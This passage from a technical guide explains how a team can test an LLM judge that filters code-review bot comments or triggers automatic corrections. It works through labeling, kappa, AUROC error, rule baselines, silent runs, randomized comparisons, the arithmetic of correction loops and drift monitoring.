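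Counting addressed comments per pull request can reverse the order. Bugbot had about 0.5 in January 2026. RovoDev averaged 2.1 comments per pull request, of which 38.7%, or about 0.8, were addressed. Greptile version 4 had 1.6 in its March test. But fixing one serious bug may matter more than several readability fixes, so the lowest count doesn't make Bugbot the worst of the three.

Even figures from the same company may not be comparable over time. Cursor's *Bugbot Effort Levels* gave an average of 0.7 bugs per run at the default setting in May 2026, but according to Digital Applied, the June announcement put the average before the update at 0.56. Either the mix of code had changed or Cursor was counting differently.

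Coding agents may make address rates harder to interpret. Bond and Ketkar observe that an agent will readily fix 100 nits in a pull request, while a person would find so many frustrating. If more developers hand review comments to agents, the address rate will rise even if the comments are no better. Wrong comments also become more harmful, because an agent may change correct code, receive another review and then have to undo its work.

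## How to test a judge step and decide whether to keep it

A team has to test its judge on its own outputs, because other companies' address rates don't show whether that judge works and published rankings of judges transfer poorly. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, a benchmark whose answers are objectively right or wrong. The team can start with a few days of labeling and move to live traffic only if the judge does well, which limits the work spent on a useless judge.

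Suppose a review bot drafts 200 comments and, at Greptile's base rate, developers want 38 of them. A judge then filters the comments as Greptile's did, with a cut-off of 7 out of 10.

### Name the decision the score drives

A low score can make a program drop a comment, redo an output, keep an agent running or block a merge, and the consequences of a mistake differ in each case. If the score doesn't affect what happens next, the team can remove the judge call without testing it.

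The team should also set its targets before it sees any results, because afterwards it could easily find a cut-off that makes almost any judge look acceptable. For the review bot, the team might require the judge to pass at least 80% of the good comments and drop at least half of the bad ones.

### Label real outputs, some of them twice

The sample should come from everything the bot drafted, including comments that an existing filter dropped. A sample of only posted comments can't be used to measure recall, because it leaves out the good comments that the filter dropped.

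The people who label the comments need a precise question, such as whether this team would change the code because of this comment. They also shouldn't see the judge's score. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labeling form showed the judge's verdict, which draws people's answers towards it. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours to label 2,458 items twice, or 12 minutes per item. Most review comments should take less time than the long reports and coding sessions in their benchmark.

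Two people should independently label, say, 50 of the comments. Suppose they both mark 7 as good and 37 as bad, and each marks 3 more as good that the other marks as bad. They agree on 88% of the comments, with a kappa of 0.63. The team can compare the judge against this level of human agreement, though with only 50 comments the kappa has a standard error of about 0.14. If the kappa were close to zero, the team would need a clearer definition of a good comment before it could test any judge.

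Comments that people disagree about should stay in the test, with their results reported separately. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right about 96% to 97% of the time overall but only 62% to 66% on ambiguous items. A test set with only clear cases would not show that difference.

### Run the judge as it will run in production

The test should use comments the bot itself wrote and the same model, prompt, temperature, batch size and conversation layout as production. The layout matters because of self-attribution bias.

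The judge should grade each comment at least three times. *Rating Roulette* found that using up to five runs did not significantly change measured stability, so three are usually enough to see whether verdicts change. Even if verdicts change, a majority vote may correct few errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 between errors in repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model, so when one vote was wrong, the others usually were too.

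Suppose a single run on the 200 comments gives these results:

| | Developers want it | Developers don't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes it | 32 | 60 |
| Judge drops it | 6 | 102 |

Precision is 32/92, or 35%, compared with 19% for a random judge. Recall is 32/38, or 84%. Raw agreement is 134/200, or 67%, and chance agreement is 0.46 × 0.19 + 0.54 × 0.81 = 0.525. Kappa is therefore (0.67 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525), or about 0.31.

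*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by balanced accuracy instead of kappa, which depends on the base rate. Balanced accuracy is 74% for the example judge and 50% for a judge that rejects everything. The team still needs to measure precision, the share of the judge's rejections that are correct, because that is what developers will see.

With only 38 good comments, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence intervals are 26% to 45% for precision and 70% to 93% for recall, so the judge's true recall may be below the 80% target.

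### How much an AUROC of 0.60 proves

The team can also calculate an AUROC from the judge's scores. Even a worthless judge seldom gets exactly 0.5 on a small sample. With m good and n bad comments, the standard error of its AUROC is approximately

SE = √((m + n + 1) / (12mn)) = √(201 / (12 × 38 × 162)) ≈ 0.05

An AUROC of 0.60 is then less than two standard errors above guessing. A worthless judge would score that high about 3% of the time. If the team tried five worthless prompts with unrelated errors, at least one would reach 0.60 about 13% of the time. The team should therefore choose its prompt and cut-off on one set of labels and report the result on another.

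Labeling 800 comments instead of 200 would halve the standard error. Adding 200 bad comments and no good ones would barely change it, because most of the error comes from having only 38 good comments. The example judge is clearly better than guessing, since its pass-or-drop verdicts alone give an AUROC of 0.74.

### Compare it with rules that need no model

A judge may have learned little more than that developers dislike comments about style. The team should therefore compare it with rules that a program can apply instantly, such as dropping short comments or whole categories. Suppose that dropping every comment about naming, formatting or documentation gives the results in the third row:

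| Filter | Good passed, of 38 | Bad passed, of 162 | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 162 | 19% | 100% | 0 |
| Random, same pass rate as the judge | 17.5 | 74.5 | 19% | 46% | 0 |
| Category rule | 30 | 58 | 34% | 79% | 0.29 |
| Judge | 32 | 60 | 35% | 84% | 0.31 |

The judge keeps two more good comments than the rule and lets through two more bad ones. This sample is too small to show a real difference, and the rule adds no delay. The judge could still be useful on the 88 comments that the rule passes, so the team should calculate its precision and recall on those alone.

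Simple rules can beat judges. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* tested ways to check whether products and places recommended by a model were in a catalog. On data from the review site Yelp, a rule that compares the words in two names had an F1 of 0.944, against 0.939 for an LLM judge. Across all the catalogs, however, the judge's largest bias was 0.075, while the largest biases of the alternatives ranged from 0.282 to 0.526. A rule that works for one team's code may also fail for another's, so a comparison of rules and judges should cover several repositories.

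### Run it silently beside the live system

If the judge beats the rules, the program can start grading live comments. It logs each score but still posts every comment as before. Dastidar says Leni runs its small trained models this way before promoting them.

A silent run collects developers' reactions to the comments that the judge would have dropped, which can't be collected once the filter is live. A bot that posts 50 comments per working day posts 1,000 in four weeks, enough to reduce the standard error of the AUROC to about 0.02 for a judge that does no better than chance. The logs also record the real delay, the cost, failed calls and any team for which the judge does badly.

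If a judge already filters the bot's comments, the team can reverse the arrangement and post everything on a random tenth of pull requests.

A silent run can't show how developers would respond to a shorter list. With fewer nits, they might read the rest more carefully.

### Compare it with no judge

To measure that effect, the team can randomly choose which repositories use the judge. Randomizing by pull request is easier, but a developer who sees ten nits on one pull request may ignore the bot on the next.

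Suppose the bot drafts ten comments per pull request. Without a judge, developers act on 1.9 of them. With the example judge, the bot posts 4.6 comments, including 1.6 that developers would have acted on anyway. The address rate (the share of posted comments that developers act on) rises from 19% to 35%, but the number of fixes falls. The judge would increase the number of fixes only if developers became more attentive and acted on more than 41% of the posted comments.

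The team should compare addressed comments per pull request as well as the address rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.9 to 1.6 addressed comments per pull request, it needs at least 300 pull requests in each group. It needs more if some pull requests attract many more comments than others, or if it assigns whole repositories to each group instead of individual pull requests.

An LLM judge that decides whether developers addressed a comment can distort this comparison if it makes different mistakes in the two groups. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) tried to correct for such mistakes with 48 human-checked items per group, but the remaining uncertainty was too large to support a conclusion. In another comparison in the paper, changing seven of 600 labels eliminated the difference between the groups. A team should have people check a random sample from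 each group without telling them which group each item came from.

### When the judge triggers a correction

If a program redoes outputs that the judge flags, precision and recall aren't enough, because the correction can also fail or cause damage. Dastidar describes such a loop with five rates:

- p is the share of outputs that are right before the check.
- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags.
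- r is the fix rate, the share of flagged wrong outputs that the correction repairs.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs that the judge flags.
- b is the breakage rate, the share of those false alarms in which the correction spoils the output.

Wrong outputs make up a share 1 − p of the total. The judge catches a fraction c of them and the correction repairs a fraction r of those, so the loop gains (1 − p)cr. Among the right outputs, it loses pfb. The new share of right outputs is

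p′ = p + (1 − p)cr − pfb

The loop therefore helps only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb

A random judge flags right and wrong outputs equally often, so c = f. Dividing both sides by this shared flag rate leaves

(1 − p)r > pb

If p = 0.9, r = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.09, so a judge that flags outputs at random lowers reliability. If it flags 30% of 1,000 outputs, it flags 30 of the 100 wrong ones and 270 of the 900 right ones. The correction repairs 15 of the wrong outputs and spoils 27 of the right ones, so reliability falls from 0.900 to 0.888.

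Rearranging the condition shows how good the judge must be:

c / f > (p / (1 − p)) × (b / r)

With these numbers, the judge must flag wrong outputs more than 1.8 times as often as right ones. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the factor p/(1 − p) grows quickly. It is 3 when 75% of outputs are right and 19 when 95% are. A loop that helped a weak model can therefore become harmful after an upgrade, even if the judge and the correction step work as before.

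### Separating the judge from the second attempt

With r = 0.5 and b = 0.1, even a random judge improves results when fewer than 83% of outputs are right. The gain comes entirely from the second attempt, and redoing every output would gain more. The team should therefore compare its loop with never redoing an output and with always redoing it.

Zhang (2026) made both comparisons for 29 open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. A trained classifier, or gate, selected which answers to send back for revision. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 17.4% to 43.0% when it revised every answer and to 43.6% with the gate, so the gate added almost nothing. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a reading test fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but rose to 86.0% with the gate. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records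 don't prove that every gate was tested on unseen data.

A detector can have a high catch rate and still be no better than chance at telling wrong answers from correct ones. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) flagged a model's values for a chemical property when eight repeated answers disagreed. This raised the catch rate from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. For Claude Sonnet 5, the detector also flagged 94% of the correct values, so the catch rate (c) was about equal to the false-alarm rate (f).

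A database check worked much better on molecular formulas. It caught 82% of the wrong ones and gave the model the correct value, and the model then fixed 97% of those. The error rate fell from 22% to 4%, close to the 4.5% that Polat and colleagues calculated from the separate rates.

### Measuring the five rates

The team needs to record whether each output was right before the loop and whether it was right afterward, because totals alone don't show how many answers the loop repaired and how many it spoiled. In Huang and colleagues' first round of review, GPT-4 had a net loss of 8 right answers. Reitich shows that this result fits anything from no repairs and 8 spoiled answers to 9 repairs and 17 spoiled answers.

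Error detection and error repair also need to be measured separately. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A better judge would have helped that model little. Leni's judge caught few errors, but the repairs were reliable.

All these rates are specific to one setup. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and the model broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also included material from another model. A team that adds context to its correction prompt should therefore measure b again.

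If spoiling an output does more harm than repairing one does good, the team can multiply the loss by a penalty, which Zhang calls λ. Zhang also subtracts the cost of the extra computation. Without that cost, the condition for λ = 3 is (1 − p)cr > 3pfb.

### What each removed comment costs

The example filter drops 102 bad comments and 6 good ones, or 17 bad comments for each good one. The category rule drops 13 for each good one, and a random filter drops 4.3, the ratio of bad to good comments in the input.

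At the invented token prices used earlier for ten comments, judging all 200 in separate calls costs about $4.84. That is less than five cents per bad comment removed and about 81 cents per good comment lost. Each lost good comment is likely worth far more than 81 cents.

Suppose a developer needs one minute to read and dismiss a bad comment. The filter then saves 102 minutes and loses six good comments, so it breaks even if a good comment is worth 17 minutes on average. If a good comment is worth 30 minutes, the filter saves 102 minutes and loses 180. The team could lower the cut-off to keep more good comments, or use the filter only for low-risk categories. This calculation leaves out the delay and the benefit of keeping developers from ignoring the bot altogether.

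### Signs of failure after launch

A judge's scores can drift when the provider updates the model. In Sunkavalli's essay study, all five changes of model version altered the judges' harshness, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the changes, but detecting the smallest change would have taken about 100 essays. A team can regrade a fixed set of its own comments every week and after every update. It should also request a specific model version if the provider allows it, though one provider withdrew a version during the study.

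**Bunched scores.** A weekly count of comments at each score shows whether they are bunching at or just above the cut-off. If they are, raising the cut-off by one point may remove half of the comments.

**Accept-all behavior.** *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a judge that passes nearly everything can look accurate when most outputs are good. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls this tendency to approve both good and bad outputs "agreeableness bias" and finds that ordinary voting doesn't fix it. Examples in the prompt can also cause it. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), examples that mostly showed acceptance raised a judge's acceptance rate to 20 to 30 percentage points above people's, while mostly showing rejection had no matching effect.

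A revision rate near 100% suggests that the model is replacing its work whether or not it needs to. In a word game tested in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

A change in the pass rate can mean that the judge has changed or that the bot has. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that helps to distinguish these cases:

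share of good outputs = (pass rate − share of bad outputs passed) / (share of good outputs passed − share of bad outputs passed)

The example judge passes 84% of good comments and 37% of bad ones. If its overall pass rate rises from 46% to 60%, the formula's estimate of the share of good comments rises from 19% to (0.60 − 0.37) / (0.84 − 0.37), or 49%. Unless the team has just improved the bot, the judge has probably become more lenient. The estimate depends on how accurately the judge's two pass rates were measured. In one case, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 labels to get a confidence interval narrower than ten points.

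The team should also keep posting a random 5% of the comments that the judge rejects. In the example, about 6% of the rejected comments are good. If developers start to act on 15% of the posted sample, the judge is rejecting good comments more often than it did in the test.

### Keep, move, replace or remove

A team can use the same criteria for a new judge and one that is already live. The team should consider an external check first. In the worked example, the team should use the category rule without the judge, unless more labels show that the judge improves on the rule.

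| What the tests show | Decision |
|---|---|
| A program can check the outcome, for example by running tests or reading a record | Replace the judge with an external check |
| The judge does better when it sees the same outputs in a new conversation | Move it to a fresh context |
| The judge still misses errors in a fresh context, and another model catches them | Move it to the other model and repeat the tests |
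| The judge approves accurate comments that developers ignore, and the team has thousands of recorded reactions | Replace it with a trained filter, as Atlassian's results suggest |
| A rule based on category or length does as well | Remove the judge and use the rule |
| With several hundred labels, the AUROC is still within two standard errors of 0.5 | Remove the judge |
| Corrections spoil more outputs than they repair | Stop the automatic corrections, and keep the judge only if its flags help a person |
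| The judge beats the simple rules, and the comparison with no judge shows a benefit worth its cost and delay | Keep it, and test it again after every change of model or prompt |
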